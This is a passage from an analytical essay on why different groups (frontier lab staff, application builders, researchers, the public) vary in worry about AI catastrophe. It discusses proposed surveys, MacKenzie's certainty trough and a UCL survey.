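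Neither existing test comes close to this. Field's reading test found no significant effect, but it was too small to detect a modest one. Its comparison group also read about a danger, in an article on blocking malicious uses of AI. In Gates's follow-up, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but there was no comparison group, so the result is compatible with no effect at all.

A better version of Gates's study would randomly assign half the participants to an interview about AI risk and the other half to an equally long one about something else. Six months later, both groups would answer the same question about extinction. If 30% of the second group were worried, the study would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 40% of the first group were worried.

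The kind of argument probably matters too. According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers prefer material written by and for people in their field, with more technical detail and less philosophy. Researchers who find Bostrom's paperclip example silly might take the same concern seriously if it came with an experiment on a real model. It may therefore be better to compare people who have seen a convincing version of an argument with people who have seen only a caricature of it.

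### Exposure to new systems

Staff at frontier AI companies can use new models before anyone else. They may see a model complete a task that outsiders still consider impossible, and they may also see faults that the company fixes before release. If this experience changes their minds, their opinions should move at particular times, which makes this explanation easier to test than the others:

| Explanation | When opinions should differ or change | Who should be affected first |
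|---|---|---|
| People choose work that fits their beliefs | Before they start the job | Nobody has to change their mind |
| Attention to future systems | Gradually, over years in the job | General AI researchers |
| Exposure to arguments | After reading or discussion | Readers in any kind of work |
| Exposure to systems | When a striking new model becomes available | Staff with early access, then everybody else |

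If the last explanation is right, the gap between company researchers and builders should open while a model is secret and shrink after its release, once builders have tried it. An annual survey could easily miss this. If a company releases one important model a year and its staff use it for four months beforehand, a survey on a random date has a one-in-three chance of falling within those months. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answers questions monthly, which is frequent enough to catch the change, but it includes few people from frontier AI companies.

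The clearest change in expected timing so far followed the public release of ChatGPT. Between the AI Impacts surveys before and after it, the date by which researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, but their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment didn't change. The release seems to have changed when researchers expected advanced AI much more than how dangerous they thought it would be. Early access to new systems could have the same effect on company staff, who would then expect AGI sooner than application builders do without being any more afraid of it.

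Two people can also form opposite opinions after seeing the same system. ChatGPT alarmed Yoshua Bengio but not Yann LeCun. Before he worried, Bengio may have needed both an argument that very capable AI would be dangerous and a system that convinced him such AI was closer than he had thought. If this is common, a new model should worry only people who already accept the argument, though it should impress the others too.

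Private access probably matters more for gradual changes than for dramatic events such as the break-in of July 2026. Outsiders soon read about a break-in, but they are much less likely to see a model take over a little more of a research team's work every month.

A company could test whether early access affects worry by surveying employees who have and haven't used an unreleased model. Both groups would hear many of the same internal messages. Ideally, the company would give access in a random order, since people who ask for early access may already have stronger opinions. If the employees with access became more worried and their colleagues caught up after the release, using the model would be the best explanation. If both groups became more worried at the same time, conversation within the company or news from outside would be a more likely cause.

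### MacKenzie's certainty trough

All three explanations assume that getting closer to a technology changes what people believe about it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a less obvious pattern while studying how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, a history he tells in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology will trust it most and those who know nothing about it will fear it.

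His alternative can be drawn as a graph, with distance from the making of the technology along the bottom and uncertainty up the side. The curve starts fairly high on the left, with the makers. It falls to its lowest point among committed users, who depend on the technology but did not produce the knowledge behind it. It then rises to its highest point on the right, among people who are hostile to the technology or committed to a rival one. An engineer who has measured how far a gyroscope drifts has specific reasons to doubt a missile's official accuracy. An officer planning an attack sees only the official figure, and a supporter of bombers has every reason to question it.

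For large language models, the researchers who train them would be the makers. Application builders whose products depend on the models would be committed users, along with many of the executives who buy those products. Distant critics would be on the right. LeCun would join them because his company is developing an alternative to language models, even though he helped create the methods those models use.

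Application builders are hard to place on the trough because they make their products from models that other people trained. An engineer who adapts a model for hospital scans knows the weak points of her own product, so she may doubt it more than the hospital's managers do. But she may know much less about how the underlying model came to behave as it does. If so, the trough would predict that she doubts the model less than the people who trained it do. The Stack Overflow surveys found plenty of distrust among developers, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because nobody asked the people who train the models the same questions.

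The trough describes uncertainty, which isn't the same as worry. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe says of climate models that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them", but she still relies on them as a guide to the planet's future. LeCun's doubts about language models make him less worried, because he doesn't expect them to become intelligent enough to take over.

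To get from uncertainty to worry, we need to know what people are uncertain about. Two claims matter most: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that people will be able to control it. For simplicity, suppose that losing control of an extremely powerful AI would always be a catastrophe. Then:

probability of catastrophe = probability that AI becomes extremely powerful × probability that people can't control it if it does

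Doubting that AI will become powerful lowers the result, while doubting that people can control it raises the result. Compare a committed user with two makers who both doubt each claim more than he does:

| Person | AI becomes extremely powerful | People can't control it | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed user | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| First maker | 60% | 10% | 6.0% |
| Second maker | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |

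Both makers fit the trough, but the first is more worried than the user and the second is less worried. So even if general AI researchers are more uncertain than builders, they need not be more worried. The trough supports the common claim only if makers doubt control much more than they doubt future progress. This may be true of staff at frontier AI companies, who have seen rapid progress firsthand. It was probably not true of the 2016 conference authors, who mostly stressed how far AI was from being general.

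### Whether the UCL survey supports the trough

Based on MacKenzie's work, O'Donovan and colleagues predicted that people closest to AI would be more uncertain about it than those "at one stage removed". They conclude that their data support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. But they never measured how close people were to the making of AI, and none of the five characteristics they used to compare people's worries shows this.

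They did find a wide range of opinions, but that doesn't mean that individuals are uncertain. If half of a group is sure that AGI is inevitable and the other half is sure that it isn't, the group is as divided as possible, but nobody in it is uncertain. The 25% who neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable may have been uncertain, but some may have disliked the question because it left AGI undefined.

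The British public, who are further from the work than AI researchers, were less enthusiastic about AI or less certain on three survey questions. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When asked what text and images AI companies should be allowed to train on, 5% of researchers and 25% of the public answered "don't know". The researchers came from many countries and the public samples only from Britain, but differences this large probably don't come from nationality alone.

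These results are consistent with MacKenzie's curve, in which uncertainty rises again among outsiders. But if researchers are more certain than the public, certainty might fall steadily with distance from the research, or it might rise among committed users before falling. The survey would need a third group, between the other two, to show whether there is a trough in uncertainty.

The team's question about how much each person's job involves AI could be used for a first test of the curve. If people who answered "somewhat" were less likely than those who answered "mostly" to choose "neither" about AGI, that would weakly support the left side of the curve. The comparison's margin of error would be only about three percentage points. However, someone who sells AI products all day would also answer "mostly", so the question can't separate makers from committed users.

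A proper test would survey researchers who train models, builders who use them, managers who buy the products and members of the public about the same system. Each person would estimate how often it will follow its instructions in unfamiliar situations and give a range they are 90% sure contains the true figure. The width of that range would measure their uncertainty. Each person would also rate how much harm a failure could do, to show whether the most uncertain people are also the most worried.
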